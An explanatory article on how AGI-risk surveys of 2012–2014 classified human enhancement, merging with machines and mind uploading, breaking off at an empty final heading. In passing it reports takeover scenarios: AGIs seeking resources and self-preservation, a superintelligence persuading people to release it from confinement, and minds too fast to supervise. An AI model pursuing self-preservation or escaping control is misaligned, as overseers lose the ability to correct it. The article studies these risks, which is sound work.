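# How AGI risk surveys of 2012–2014 classified merging with machines and human enhancement

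## What were these surveys, and what did they mean by merger, enhancement and uploading?

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, means an AI that performs at or above human level across a wide variety of domains, including new ones. Around 2012, a small circle of computer scientists, philosophers and futurists argued that such a system might arrive within the century and might harm people on a global scale. They proposed many remedies. Some wanted governments to regulate or ban the research, while others worked on ways to confine an AGI or to design one that would respect human values. Still others wanted to keep humanity from falling far behind by raising human intelligence, joining human minds to machines, or copying those minds into software.

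In *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk* (2015), Kaj Sotala and Roman Yampolskiy collected and sorted these remedies. Sotala had been a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit organisation in Berkeley, California, and Yampolskiy is a computer scientist at the University of Louisville. Their paper is subtitled "a survey", meaning a review of published work rather than a questionnaire. They counted human enhancement among the "societal proposals", and thought it could help for a while but would not be enough alone. The philosopher Nick Bostrom discussed the same technologies in his book *Superintelligence* (2014), chiefly as possible routes to intelligence far above the human level.

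### Why AGI looked dangerous

Sotala and Yampolskiy adopted a definition of catastrophic risk as one that could seriously damage human well-being worldwide and kill ten million people or more, and of existential risk as one that threatens human extinction. They thought AGI might pose either kind of risk, and they gave two accounts of how machines could gain enough power to do such harm.

One is gradual. Employers have a reason to give a job to a machine that does it about as well as a person and costs less, and AGI would extend that reason to nearly all tasks. People would then rely on AGIs for decisions as well as labour. Over time the machines would become harder to replace, even if they stopped being obedient. This could happen without anyone making an obvious mistake. There was already a small example in narrow AI, the kind built for one task. Rapid automated trading contributed to the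 "flash crash" of the stock market in 2010, and such systems can do damage before a human supervisor can react.

The other account describes a sudden takeoff, these writers' term for the rise of AGI from roughly human level to far above it. In a soft takeoff, AGIs become much more powerful than people, but slowly enough that people can keep intervening and making corrections. In a hard takeoff, an AGI gains effective control of the world within a few years or less. Sotala and Yampolskiy took the distinction from Stephan Bugaj and Ben Goertzel, who had reserved "hard" for a period of months, but lengthened the period because even a few years might be too short for society to respond properly.

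They describe three ways a hard takeoff could happen. The simplest is a hardware overhang, in which computers improve faster than AGI software does. Estimates of the brain's computing capacity ran from 10¹⁴ operations per second (the roboticist Hans Moravec) to about 10¹⁷ (Bostrom). In November 2012 the fastest supercomputer reached about 10¹⁶ floating-point operations per second, though the comparison is rough because the units differ. If the software came last, its owners could run thousands or millions of copies at once on existing machines. In a speed explosion, an AGI designs faster hardware, moves onto it, and designs the next generation in less time, until it meets physical limits. This loop is slower for as long as the factories need human workers. In an intelligence explosion, an AGI improves the quality of the software by designing a more intelligent AGI, which then does the same.

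A takeoff might also start soft and turn hard. If people and AGIs develop the next system together, and the machines' share of the work takes almost no time, the human share sets the pace. Cutting that share from all of the work to half can at most double the speed, which might leave everyone feeling fairly safe. Cutting it from half to one per cent increases the speed far more. Sotala and Yampolskiy put this second gain at ninety-nine times, which looks like a mistake, because under Amdahl's law, the rule from computer engineering to which they compare the effect, the limit is 0.50 divided by 0.01, or fifty. (A hundredfold is the gain over a project with no automation.) Their point still holds with the corrected figure, since most of the acceleration comes at the end, when little human work is left to remove.

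Power would matter less if AGIs could be trusted to have the right goals. The worry was more about indifference than malice. Steve Omohundro, a computer scientist, and Bostrom had each argued that extra resources and self-preservation are useful for almost any goal, so even a machine with a harmless aim would have reason to take what it needed without regard for anyone's safety. No one knew how to write human values in a form that a machine could safely pursue, either. A machine told to maximise the satisfaction of human preferences might alter people's brains to make their desires easy to satisfy. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, argued that getting most of the values right might not be enough. An AGI that lacked only the value of novelty could fill a solar system with minds that relive one excellent experience over and over.

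Sotala and Yampolskiy concluded that a response must ensure that most AGIs, perhaps nearly all, are either safe or unable to do considerable harm. They thought writers often forgot this condition. A remedy that protects one careful laboratory, or improves one group of people, does not meet it unless it also accounts for everyone else's AGIs.

Sotala and Yampolskiy acknowledged that most academics did not accept the argument at the time. They discussed people who thought AGI was remote, including the cognitive scientists Douglas Hofstadter and Steven Pinker. They also discussed the economist Robin Hanson, who expected AGI to make the economy double in months but regarded this mainly as an economic transition like the Industrial Revolution. The predicted dates were the weakest part of the case. Many writers had predicted AGI within twenty to one hundred years, but experts had a terrible record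 at such predictions, and Sotala and Yampolskiy concluded that nobody should be highly confident either that AGI would arrive this century or that it would not.

### From draft to journal article

The survey went through several versions. In November 2012 Sotala, Yampolskiy and Muehlhauser (2012) put a draft online and took comments for a week, until 23 November. Muehlhauser ran the Singularity Institute (SI) at the time, which renamed itself MIRI a few months later. The announcement described the paper as a survey more than an argument, with comments on the proposals "from an SI-ish point of view". The paper was meant for the sequel to *Singularity Hypotheses*, a collection of essays published that year. They hid the draft after the week of comments to avoid annoying future publishers.

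MIRI first published the paper in July 2013, as its technical report 2013-2. By then Muehlhauser was no longer an author, though he is thanked in the journal version for "extensive assistance". MIRI explained that, at 60 pages, the text was too long for a journal. Sotala gave the length as 82 pages in a post on his own website, *Responses to Catastrophic AGI Risk*. Olle Häggström (2013), a mathematical statistician in Gothenburg who recommended the report on his blog that month, counted 78 pages, including 19 of references. MIRI's lower figure probably leaves out the references. MIRI was known for writing long papers. On the LessWrong forum, where many readers had commented on the drafts, one reader asked on the discussion page for *Responses to Catastrophic AGI Risk* whether MIRI had considered writing shorter versions that journals would accept.

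The survey eventually appeared in a physics journal because of a meeting on emerging technologies that Häggström organised at the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences in Stockholm on 17 March 2014. According to the programme, which Häggström (2014) posted beforehand, Yampolskiy would survey the proposed responses to AGI risk, "with particular focus on solutions advocated in my own work". The academy's journal, *Physica Scripta*, received the article on 15 April 2014, accepted it on 13 November and published it online on 19 December, in a volume dated 2015. This is why some writers cite the survey as a work of 2013, some as 2014 and some as 2015. The journal labelled the article an "invited comment", though the authors thank two anonymous reviewers. A corrigendum published in 2015 corrected reference list entries for works by Goertzel, Hanson, Yudkowsky and the computer scientist Bill Hibbard,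 but did not change the argument.

The survey's stated aim was to give "a map of the field to newcomers and veterans alike". Sotala, who says he wrote the vast majority of the 2013 report, called it the first comprehensive survey of its field and thought it covered every major kind of proposal, if not every example. The claim is plausible because the literature was so small. When the draft came out, its authors said they had met nobody who knew all the proposals, and that they hadn't known them all either.

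When Sotala and Yampolskiy rank enhancement against other responses, they do so with a prior commitment to one of the alternatives. MIRI existed to promote research on making AGI safe by design, and their conclusion agrees with those who regard funding such research as the primary solution. That does not make them wrong, and they are fairly open about their position. Most groups of proposals end with a separate passage headed "our view", so a reader can usually tell the summary from the opinion.

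Bostrom's *Superintelligence* came out in mid-2014, while Sotala and Yampolskiy's article was with the journal. In a footnote, they call the book an important work that adds some proposals and discusses many of those they had reviewed, but explain that they had no time to revise the article to take proper account of it. The book and the journal version are therefore not replies to each other, even where they classify the same technology differently.

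### What the terms cover

Enhancement is the broadest of the terms and covers any increase in human mental capacity, by whatever means. In the Stockholm programme, Häggström listed "genetic, pharmaceutical or electronic" means. A pill that improved a healthy person's memory would count, as would a genetic change that made children cleverer. Moral enhancement, the use of technology to give people better motives, is a related idea. Sotala and Yampolskiy discuss it mostly elsewhere, as a way to foster good values in the society that AGIs would join.

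Merger is enhancement by joining a human mind to machine components or to an AI. The clearest case in the survey is a proposal by the computer scientist Peter Turney to link AGIs directly to human brains, so that the two become one entity. Earlier, in 1966, C. Maxwell Cade speculated about people gradually merging with machines by replacing their body parts with mechanical ones.

A brain–computer interface is a device that carries signals between a brain and a computer. One example is an implant that lets a paralysed patient move a cursor by intending to move it. This restores a lost ability without making the patient more intelligent, so an interface is not necessarily an enhancement. It becomes a means of merger only when the computer adds to the person's own thinking. The inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil expected interfaces of this sort to come first, followed by tiny robots inside the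 brain and finally by complete uploading.

Whole brain emulation means software that reproduces the workings of a particular brain closely enough to behave as that brain does. The brain need not be human. If researchers scanned a mouse's brain in detail and turned the scan into a program that ran a maze as the mouse had, the program would be a whole brain emulation, but it would not make any human more intelligent.

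Uploading is the same procedure carried out on a person, and the resulting mind is an upload. For example, a mathematician whose brain was scanned and who went on proving theorems as a program would be an upload. Sotala and Yampolskiy call the procedure "mind uploading" and describe it as transferring the information in a human brain to a computer system so that the mind can run there. They trace to Moravec the proposal that people might keep up with AGIs this way.

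Merger is a kind of enhancement, and brain–computer interfaces are among the tools for it. Uploading is whole brain emulation applied to humans. Whether uploading is also enhancement depends on what happens after the scan, because a faithful copy running at the original's speed would have exactly the original's abilities. It becomes enhancement when the upload is run faster, copied or edited. Sotala and Yampolskiy include this further step when they describe human minds "made to run on computers and then augmented".

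They are less precise about merger. Their introduction lists "merging with machines" among the proposals they consider most promising in the medium term, and refers the reader to section 3.4. That section is titled "Enhance human capabilities" and is mostly about uploading, and their conclusion refers to it as "human capability enhancement". So "merging with machines" in the introduction means the whole category, including uploads and cognitive enhancement, although the phrase suggests only a brain wired to a computer.

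## Why was human enhancement classed as a societal response?

Sotala and Yampolskiy sorted the proposed responses to AGI risk into three classes. They put human enhancement in the same class as regulation and bans.

| Class | What a measure changes | What the class contains |
|---|---|---|
| Societal proposals | People and institutions | Do nothing; integrate AGIs with society; regulate research; enhance human capabilities; relinquish technology |
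| External constraints | What a particular AGI can reach or do | Confinement, for instance in a virtual world; other AGIs that keep it in check |
| Internal constraints | An AGI's own design or goals | AGIs that only answer questions; built-in rules; learned human values; human-like architectures; formal verification (mathematical proof that a design behaves as intended) |

"Enhance human capabilities", the category that includes merging with machines, fits oddly among the other societal responses. A government regulates research on behalf of a whole society, but a person who takes a memory drug or gets a brain implant may be acting alone and have no opinion about AGI.

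Sotala and Yampolskiy give no argument for classing human enhancement as a societal response, so any criterion has to be reconstructed. The most likely one is whether a proposal changes the AGI or the world around it. Confining an AGI or giving it better goals requires changing that particular machine or its restraints. A memory drug works the same way whatever machines exist, and if it reduces the risk, it does so by changing the people who must deal with them. Enhancing one person would make little difference, so the proposal only matters as a response to AGI if it changes what humanity can do, and in that sense it is societal.

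The "do nothing" family fits this criterion less well. It covers people who think AGI is too remote or too harmless to worry about, and those who would accept being replaced by it. None of them wants to change society. The societal class may therefore be partly a catch-all for responses that are not ways to build or contain a machine. The earlier papers that Sotala and Yampolskiy drew on give some support to both readings.

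### Enhancement as a way to get the values right

In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) had already considered how people should design AGIs to improve the chances of a good outcome from an intelligence explosion. He divided safety measures into internal constraints, which concern the structure of the AI itself, and external constraints, which concern "the relations between an AI and ourselves".

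Chalmers had no separate class for societal responses. He observed that financial, intellectual and military competition might lead developers to ignore any constraints, but largely set aside the question of how anyone would impose them. Elsewhere in his paper, he listed bans among the "defeaters", his word for anything that stops intelligent systems from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems. He had discussed the possibility of a ban with cadets and staff at the West Point military academy. The consensus was that the United States would not try to prevent advanced AI, because that would only make a foreign power more likely to build it first. Sotala and Yampolskiy classed as societal proposals much of what Chalmers had left out or treated as an obstacle to the intelligence explosion.

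He did, however, discuss enhancement at length under internal constraints, which he divided into limits on an AI's abilities and limits on its values. A machine that answers questions but has no goals of its own might be fairly safe in responsible hands. He doubted that this safeguard could last, since people would eventually make AIs with abilities like ours, "if only through brain emulation", and then enhance them.

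Chalmers distinguished human-based AI, in which every system is an extended human or an emulation of one, from non-human-based AI, which people design from scratch. Human-based AI looks better on values, because such a system would probably have the same basic values as the person it came from. Those values are imperfect, but we understand the imperfections well. Designers of any other system would have to supply its values, by programming them directly or by rewarding and selecting certain behaviour, and Chalmers thought a mistake could be disastrous even if it looked mild. For example, if an AI valued scientific progress and was neutral about human existence, people would have no reason to expect to survive in the long run.

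In a footnote he reduced his advice to seven maxims. The first is to create human-based AI before other kinds, if possible, and the second is to give AI human-friendly values if it is not. The others are to make early AIs averse to creating successors, to go slowly, to build AIs in virtual worlds, to give them no way out of those worlds, and to let in as little information about us as possible. His first choice for making the machines themselves safe was therefore the technology that Sotala and Yampolskiy treat as a way to improve society's position. He did not expect it to be the only kind of AI, because other research programmes might well succeed sooner and he thought it was probably unrealistic to deter them.

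His external constraints were meant mainly for non-human AI. The ideal was a "leakproof" virtual world in which people could study an AI before giving it access to ours. He concluded that this was unattainable, because people must at least observe the AI to learn anything from it, and a superintelligence that knew something of human psychology could find a way to persuade them to let it out. Imperfect confinement might still help with early systems. He described external constraints in terms of the relations between people and AI, which, read literally, would include raising human abilities as well as restricting the AI's. But he used the category only for measures applied to the machine, and Sotala and Yampolskiy's category of external constraints is equally narrow.

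### Enhancement as a place for people

Chalmers returned to enhancement later in the paper, this time to consider what would happen to humans if AIs more intelligent than any human already existed. He saw four options, which he named extinction, isolation, inferiority and integration.

Extinction needs no discussion. In isolation, people would have little or no contact with the machines, perhaps because one side lived in a virtual world. He thought many would find this unattractive because it would mean turning away from progress elsewhere. Under inferiority, people and AIs would share a world, but people would be the lesser party. He thought this might be unworkable because the machines would almost certainly be enormously faster, and that it would in any case threaten to make human lives less significant. He preferred a world in which people and AIs were peers.

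Through integration with machines, people would become superintelligent themselves, either by enhancing their brains or by emulating them and enhancing the emulation. In the long run, matching the machines would probably mean giving up the biological brain entirely.

Chalmers allowed that enhancement might be how people first create an AI of more than human intelligence. It might also come afterwards, perhaps because AIs built by some other method had been designed to value our enhancement. In that case somebody has already solved the safety problem, so integration is one of the benefits and cannot also be the solution. A society that hopes to reduce the risk by merging needs enhancement to produce the first such AI, or at least to arrive before the machines are too far ahead for people to catch up.

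Sotala and Yampolskiy group two purposes under the heading "enhance human capabilities." Someone may want to upload a person to obtain a powerful mind with familiar values, or to stop people from becoming irrelevant. The heading describes the second purpose much better than the first.

### From "indirect solutions" to a family of its own

The survey's more immediate predecessor is *What to Do with the Singularity Paradox?* (Yampolskiy, 2012), which Yampolskiy presented at a conference in 2011 and published in the proceedings. The paper begins with the fear that superintelligent machines would be "too dumb to possess commonsense". If told to make everyone happy, such a machine might kill everyone, since no unhappy people would then remain. It might also perform lobotomies, use plastic surgery to give people permanent smiles, or hand out a daily cocktail of drugs. Yampolskiy collected the proposed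 remedies and sorted them into five categories.

Yampolskiy put merging with machines among the "indirect solutions", together with the hope that machines would need us for something and the view that they deserve to replace us. He described the nine methods in this category as highly diverse, some of them extreme and others no solution at all. Of his other categories, prevention of development covered bans, limits on hardware and a monitoring system to stop dangerous technologies. Restricted deployment covered confinement and question-answering machines. Incorporation into society relied on law, economics and upbringing to make machines behave, and self-monitoring covered built-in rules and friendly goals.

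He justified merger in two different ways. He introduced it as a way for people to keep up with the machines, either through uploading, as Kurzweil proposed, or through implants, as the engineer Kevin Warwick did. When he evaluated it, he wrote that joining the machines would defeat the paradox "by supplying our common sense to the machines". Unlike the first justification, which is about what people can do, this one makes merger a way of designing a safer AGI, much as human-based AI was for Chalmers, because a human mind would repair a defect in the machine.

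Yampolskiy judged each proposal by whether anyone could carry it out and whether it would then work. Most failed at least one of these tests. He thought a worldwide ban was unlikely to pass and impossible to enforce. Laws for machines would be easy to introduce, but any slightly intelligent machine would find the loopholes. He thought a machine with a lasting desire to be friendly to people would very likely work, but nobody knew how to build one. He called merger feasible, "in particular the cyborgs option", and likely to work, though he feared a "Pyrrhic victory" in which people lost their humanity while defending it. Merger was the remedy he rated best on these two tests, although he had described the category it belonged to as a mixture of extreme ideas and non-solutions. His judgments were brief, with little argument behind them, and he did not explain how people with implants would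 keep pace with machines that went on improving.

The survey dropped the earlier indirect category, moving acceptance of human replacement to "do nothing" and making merger a family of its own. It also moved machines that only answer questions from restricted deployment to internal constraints. Ben Goertzel's monitoring AI had been classed as a way to prevent development, but the survey classes its successor, the "AGI Nanny", as an internal constraint, because somebody would have to design an AGI to do that job. The last two changes support the reconstructed criterion, since both put a proposal that depends on how someone builds an AGI in the class for AGI design, even if its purpose was to restrain other machines.

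Under the same rule, proposals for merging with machines should have been split between two categories. Making people smarter or faster would be a societal response, while building a machine that gets its common sense from a human brain would be a matter of AGI design. Sotala and Yampolskiy classed all of these proposals as societal responses. Perhaps they went by the usual slogan for merging, which Yampolskiy had given as "If you can't beat them, join them" and which describes something people do.

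*Intelligence explosion* (Muehlhauser and Salamon, 2012), from the same small circle, was organised around three claims rather than by what a remedy acts on. The first is that there is a substantial chance of human-level AI before 2100. The second is that, if it comes, there is a good chance that an intelligence explosion will lead to vastly superhuman AI. The third is that an uncontrolled explosion could destroy everything we value, while a controlled one would be enormously beneficial. The paper ends with recommendations for making a controlled explosion more likely. In this arrangement, emulation bears first on when human-level AI will arrive, because a working emulation of a human brain would itself be a human-level AI. Cognitive enhancement could affect both the date and the chance of control, since cleverer researchers might speed up AI and might also make it safer. The three claims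 don't require classing an emulation as part of society or as a machine.

### Four cases at the boundary

In 1991, Turney proposed wiring an AGI to a human brain, an idea that Sotala and Yampolskiy discuss under enhancement. In the passage that Yampolskiy quotes, Turney introduces it as an approach to "controlling" a superintelligence, and says that with a strong enough link "it makes no sense to ask who is controlling whom".

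How a proposal to link a person to an AGI is classed depends largely on the strength of the link. If the person watches the AGI's plans on a screen and can veto them, this is ordinary supervision, an external constraint. If the plans pass through the person's brain and cannot form without it, the brain has become a component of the AGI, and its motives are part of the AGI's internal design. The person has also gained the computer's abilities, so this is human enhancement, a societal response. One proposal can therefore belong to any of the three classes, and an engineer could move it between them by changing the connection. The societal label fits if the aim is to make the person more capable, but Turney's stated aim was to control the machine.

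Researchers could use an upload as a source of values for an AGI. They would scan a volunteer, ask the upload thousands of questions about what people want, and build the AGI to act on the answers. If the upload ran at normal speed and was no cleverer than the volunteer, nobody's abilities would have increased. The proposal would be an internal constraint, even though it uses uploading, a technology from the enhancement family.

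A stored upload might even help with another danger Chalmers raised, that an AI meant to fulfil our values would change them instead. If the AI's goals referred to the upload, it would gain nothing by altering living people, provided that it could not alter the upload as well. Yampolskiy had a simpler version of the idea, in which friendly machines would need people to tell them what a human would do. He classed this as an indirect solution, along with merger, but he classed Yudkowsky's plan for AIs that would study human nature and work out what people want as self-monitoring. Both ideas are about getting human values into a machine, and he separated them by whether people or the AIs themselves supply the knowledge.

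A human-like AGI is a mind that engineers build to learn and reason roughly as people do, without copying anyone. Sotala and Yampolskiy treat this as an internal constraint. This fits the criterion, because nobody has been enhanced. Chalmers would class it as non-human-based, since it is neither an extended human nor an emulation. One of his reasons for favouring human-based AI, that we would understand it, also applies to a human-like AGI, but less strongly.

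The classification becomes difficult when engineers copy the human mind more closely. They might begin with general principles from psychology, then reproduce the typical wiring of a human brain, and finally scan one particular brain with its memories. Only the last of these is an upload, so it is classed as a societal response rather than as AGI design. Yet the safety argument at every step is that a mind built like ours may want roughly what we want, and if anything a closer copy strengthens that argument. The classification depends on whether there is an original person who can be said to have been enhanced. This has much less bearing on other people's safety than it has importance for that person.

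An upload that is itself a powerful digital mind is both the person and the AGI. In the other three cases the two are separate, so one can ask which of them a proposal changes. Chalmers used emulation in his first argument that human-level AI is possible. He argued that the brain is a machine, that people will be able to emulate it, and that the emulation will be an AI. He measured intelligence for this argument by behaviour alone, so it does not depend on whether an emulation is conscious. By the same standard, an upload that performs at human level across many domains is an AGI, and a faster or improved one is an AGI that might be dangerous.

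The other two classes therefore apply to uploads as well. A cautious project might confine its first upload until it knew how the upload behaved. Yampolskiy compared confinement to putting a dangerous person in prison, which would be almost literally true for an upload. Chalmers thought that switching off a simulation full of conscious AIs would be "a form of genocide", though he saw nothing to prevent people from slowing it down. Editing an upload's motives would be an internal constraint, but it would also mean altering a person's mind.

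### What the societal label brings out, and what it hides

Classing enhancement as a societal response draws attention to some of its problems. An enhancement has to be invented, tested, paid for and accepted before it can help, and some people will get it before others. Uploads would raise legal and political questions, which Chalmers mentioned but left to other writers. Most importantly, enhancing people does nothing to an AGI in someone else's laboratory, so enhancement alone does not meet Sotala and Yampolskiy's condition about nearly all AGIs. This is easier to notice when enhancement is listed beside regulation than when it is listed among safe designs.

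The societal label obscures the fact that some of these proposals would create the sort of mind that the other two classes are meant to control. A reader looking for ways to give an AGI acceptable motives will turn to the internal constraints and may miss the argument that most attracted Chalmers to human-based AI. Bostrom, in *Superintelligence*, did count starting from a human mind as a way to shape a superintelligence's motives. The label also covers technologies that differ greatly in how close they come to creating an artificial mind. A memory drug contains no machine, so it fits the societal class easily. An implant that only restores movement also fits, but one that does part of a person's thinking is harder to place, and an upload is the hardest.

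## How was enhancement supposed to reduce the risk?

Sotala and Yampolskiy give four accounts of how enhancement might make AGI less dangerous, without clearly separating them. People might improve as fast as the machines do. They might become better at solving hard problems in general, including the problem of AGI risk. A team of fast uploads might gain time for safety research. An AGI might learn human values by studying an upload. These accounts depend on different assumptions, so an objection to one may not apply to the others.

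### Keeping level with the machines

Sotala and Yampolskiy introduce enhancement as a way to give humanity "a level playing field" while AGIs improve, whereas regulation would limit the AGIs that people build. They write that gains in AGI capability would in principle not be a problem if people could raise themselves to the same level.

The oldest enhancement proposal the survey cites is Cade's, from 1966, that people might gradually replace their body parts with mechanical ones. This could only work if the replacement extended to the brain, since a mechanical heart does not help anyone think faster. *Mind Uploading*, a 2014 excerpt from an earlier paper by Chalmers, names the gradual replacement of brain parts as one way to match the speed and capacity of nonbiological systems. Moravec had proposed uploading for the same purpose in 1988, though he later doubted that uploads could compete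 with AGIs unless they became radically non-human. Warwick preferred cyborgs, people who keep their brains and add machinery. The survey covers Cade and Warwick in barely a sentence and does not explain how either proposal would let people keep pace with a machine that kept improving.

Kurzweil's 2005 sequence, from brain–computer interfaces to nanobots in the brain to full uploading, connects these ideas. It lets people begin without giving anything up. Sotala and Yampolskiy add that people could not stop halfway, because the biological part of a hybrid would hold back the rest. Amdahl's law applies here as it does to automated research: if neurons still do a tenth of a person's thinking, that person can think at most ten times faster, however good the machinery is. An upload has no neurons, so this limit doesn't apply to it. Its owner can also copy it, which matters if a hardware overhang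 would let AGIs run in thousands or millions of copies.

Randal Koene, a neuroscientist who worked with Carboncopies, an organisation that promotes whole brain emulation, made a fuller case for parity in 2012. The survey's one-sentence summary is that he criticises plans for safe AGI and considers uploading more feasible and more reliable. He thought it unrealistic to assume the global cooperation that a safe AGI would need, and pointed out that nobody knew how to build one. People want AGIs because they would learn and adapt, and he saw a contradiction in a machine that could adapt in every respect except its friendly goals. For uploading, by contrast, he set out a series of emulation projects that he believed people could complete within a few decades.

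Koene expected safety to come from a balance of intelligence, not from proof that uploads were safe. He observed that humans already live in such a balance, since none is far more intelligent than the others, and he wanted uploading to create a similar one. This would require that no person, group or machine got far ahead, so a hard takeoff would ruin it.

Koene's point about adaptable minds also applies to uploads. In the abstract of *Embracing competitive developments*, an earlier version of the argument, he predicted that some thinking entities would learn to modify their own reward mechanisms, and he saw evidence that humans had already begun to. So an upload couldn't promise to keep its present values any more than an AGI could. Koene can accept this because he relies on competition between equals, not on anyone's fixed motives. But then uploading is more reliable than safe AGI only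 as long as the competitors remain equal. Uploading would also have to arrive before unsafe AGI, and it may not be easier than building one, even if it is easier than building a *safe* AGI.

The general argument for parity also has a gap, because equals can still do each other terrible harm. Biologists today have roughly equal abilities, yet one of them might release a virus that the rest could not contain. Matching an AGI's abilities protects people only if defence is about as easy as attack, or if the AGI has something to lose from a fight. The survey uses the phrase "in principle" without discussing these conditions.

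It also matters who is enhanced. If only a few hundred uploads kept level with the machines, the rest of humanity would depend on them for protection. Sotala and Yampolskiy seem to have something like this in mind. In a footnote, they set aside whether an upload is conscious and whether it is the same person as the original, because a population of uploads that worked to protect against AGIs would be useful either way. That is reasonable when the subject is risk, but both questions still matter to anyone who hopes to survive as an upload.

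### Solving problems better

Enhancement could also help people who never compete with an AGI directly. Cleverer researchers might find out how to make AGIs safe before anyone builds one, and they would not have to be as intelligent as a superintelligent machine to do so.

For this idea the survey relies on Philippe Verdoux, who suggested that cognitive enhancement might turn incomprehensible mysteries into tractable problems. (Verdoux seems to have been a pen name of the writer Phil Torres, since *Rational Capitulationism* (Torres 2009) refers to a paper published under Verdoux's name as "my recent paper".) The distinction comes from philosophers who think that some questions are permanently beyond human understanding. *Will cognitive enhancement technology make us dumber?* (Torres 2010) compares such mysteries to arithmetic, which a monkey cannot learn. A problem is a question that people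 have the concepts to answer, even if they haven't answered it yet. Torres hoped that enhancement would move the boundary between mysteries and problems, and thought a qualitative change in the mind more promising than an increase in its capacity, though greater capacity might also work.

Verdoux's 2010 article on existential risk identified two limits on our ability to assess and remove such risks, one set by a problem's type and the other by its size or complexity. The survey's summary covers only the first, through the contrast between mysteries and problems. A problem can also be too big for people to solve, even though somebody understands each of its parts. For problems of this kind, Verdoux (2010), in *Notes to Why "Why Transhumanism Won't Work" Won't Work*, suggested that enhancement could narrow the gap between what one person knows and what the whole group knows, perhaps until each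 individual knows as much as everyone together.

AGI risk seems hard to assess at least partly because judging the proposals well requires knowledge of computer science, economics, moral philosophy and the history of arms control, and few people know all of these. A survey is one way to deal with that breadth without enhancement. In *The end of inquiry?*, Maarten Boudry and his co-authors later made a similar point in a general argument against the mysterians, who regard some questions as permanent mysteries. An unaided brain has strict limits, but people extend their minds with tools and with one another, and they can combine these aids without any obvious end. The mysterians would therefore have to show that no combination of aids could bring us closer to an answer. If this is right, people with unmodified brains can get some of what Verdoux wanted from enhancement.

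Verdoux's other article, from 2011, is about the future of philosophy, which the survey does not mention. It considers inflationism, which the philosopher Mark Walker had proposed. Others had responded to philosophy's slow progress by lowering its ambitions, but Walker's *Prolegomena to Any Future Philosophy* suggested using technology to create beings that might be better philosophers. This is relevant to AGI because one obstacle to a safe AGI is philosophical. Sotala and Yampolskiy cite the view that every moral theory so far would have undesirable results if a superintelligent machine put it into practice.

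Small gains in thinking ability might add up across many people. Hot Air's *The case for radically enhancing humanity* (2018) repeats Bostrom's calculation that if all of the world's 10 million scientists became one per cent better at thinking, hardly any of them would notice, but science would speed up by about as much as if 100,000 more scientists had joined. The 100,000 figure is one per cent of 10 million, so the calculation assumes that a slight improvement in every scientist is worth the same as a proportional increase in their number.

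The difficulty is that the calculation covers science as a whole, including the scientists who build AGIs. Sotala and Yampolskiy object that better problem-solving would also make dangerous technologies easier to develop, and the article that repeats Bostrom's figure concedes that faster science could have disadvantages.

How serious this is depends on what limits the speed of each kind of work. Suppose that, at the present rate, AGI is thirty years away and a method for making it safe is forty years away. If general enhancement doubles the speed of all research, AGI arrives in fifteen years and the safety method in twenty, so the gap is shorter but AGI still comes first. Now suppose that AGI must wait thirty years for hardware that cleverer researchers cannot speed up. Doubling the speed of research then brings the safety method in twenty years, ten years before it is needed. The survey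 does not choose between these cases, and its discussion of regulation expresses uncertainty about which kinds of technical progress society should accelerate.

One reply to the objection is that if more intelligence makes the world more dangerous, less should make it safer. Yet hardly anyone would recommend putting lead in the drinking water to lower people's intelligence. This shows that people value intelligence, but they may do so for reasons unrelated to extinction. A less intelligent population might well have built neither nuclear weapons nor AGI and had much worse lives.

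The philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu took the objection more seriously. They argued that scientific progress gives people new ways to do enormous harm, and that cognitive enhancement would make this worse by speeding up that progress. They hoped to offset the danger with moral enhancement, through genetic or other biological changes to people's motives. The survey presents this mildly, as a possibility that cognitive enhancement "should be combined with moral enhancement" to encourage cooperation. Without moral enhancement, Persson and Savulescu's reasoning comes close to an argument for stopping science, though they did not draw that conclusion. They also admitted that moral enhancement on the necessary scale did not exist and was unlikely to exist soon.

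So moral enhancement might well arrive after the dangers it was meant to reduce. A drug that improves memory is useful to its buyer, but a drug that makes people more cooperative mostly benefits others, and it would have to reach those least inclined to take it. Walker was more optimistic about enhancing both intelligence and virtue. He thought that fears about dangerous technology come down to fears of stupidity or viciousness, and that the brightest and most virtuous leaders would therefore be posthumans. His argument assumes that the same people receive both improvements.

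### Running a research team faster

Sotala and Yampolskiy suggest that uploading might allow a small group to get ahead of everybody else. If someone developed it before AGI, they could upload a research team and run it vastly faster. The team would then have far more time to develop any of the other responses to AGI. The uploads would be a means of producing a safeguard rather than the safeguard itself.

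The survey gives no figures, but we can calculate how much time the team would experience by multiplying the calendar time by the speed-up. At 1,000 times human speed, a lead of one month gives the team 1,000 months, or about 83 years. Twenty researchers would do nearly 1,700 person-years of work in that month. At only ten times human speed, the same lead gives them ten months, which is useful but hardly decisive.

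These figures overstate the proposal's benefit, because the outside world does not speed up with the team. A two-week laboratory experiment would feel to them like about 38 years, an hour's wait for an outside colleague's answer like six weeks, and a three-hour test of an AI program on an ordinary computer like four months. The team would be much better suited to proofs and concepts than to trial and error. If making AGI safe turned out to require building many systems and watching how they failed, the team would spend most of the 83 years waiting.

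The plan also depends on hardware. Sotala and Yampolskiy quote estimates of the brain's capacity which imply that a single upload running at 1,000 times normal speed would need 10¹⁷ to 10²⁰ operations per second. Even the lower figure would take about ten of the fastest supercomputers of November 2012 for each uploaded researcher. The true requirement might be higher, because an emulation may have to reproduce low-level details of the brain, and early uploads could easily run slower than people. The plan works best if computers are already far more powerful than emulation requires when the first scan succeeds. That surplus, known as a hardware overhang, would also help a newly invented AGI.

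The team must also be among the first. Sotala and Yampolskiy thought that it might avoid "trading safety for speed" if enough subjective time passed before anyone else could run such a team. This answers Chalmers's worry that competition would lead developers to ignore safety, because the group has no competitors at its own speed during its lead. Once a rival starts its own fast uploads, the original team keeps its 83-year start but has to hurry, and the rival may prefer to use its extra years to build an AGI.

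Finally, such a group might wield tremendous power, so its members "would need to be extremely reliable and trustworthy". Supervision could not do much to replace trust. Each calendar day would last about two years and nine months for the team, so a supervisor who read its reports every evening would be reviewing nearly three years of work at a time. Closer supervision would mean slowing the team down and giving up the advantage. The project would have to choose trustworthy people beforehand and hope that they stayed that way through 83 years together. Sotala and Yampolskiy do not explain how to choose them, or who should do it.

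The requirement resembles the problem the team is meant to solve, since in both cases people must trust minds they cannot keep up with. The requirement is probably easier to meet with uploads, because people have long experience judging one another's characters and a research group could include members who distrust each other. But the survey's standard is extreme reliability, and nobody has tested a human character at anything like this speed or with this much power.

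### Learning values from an upload

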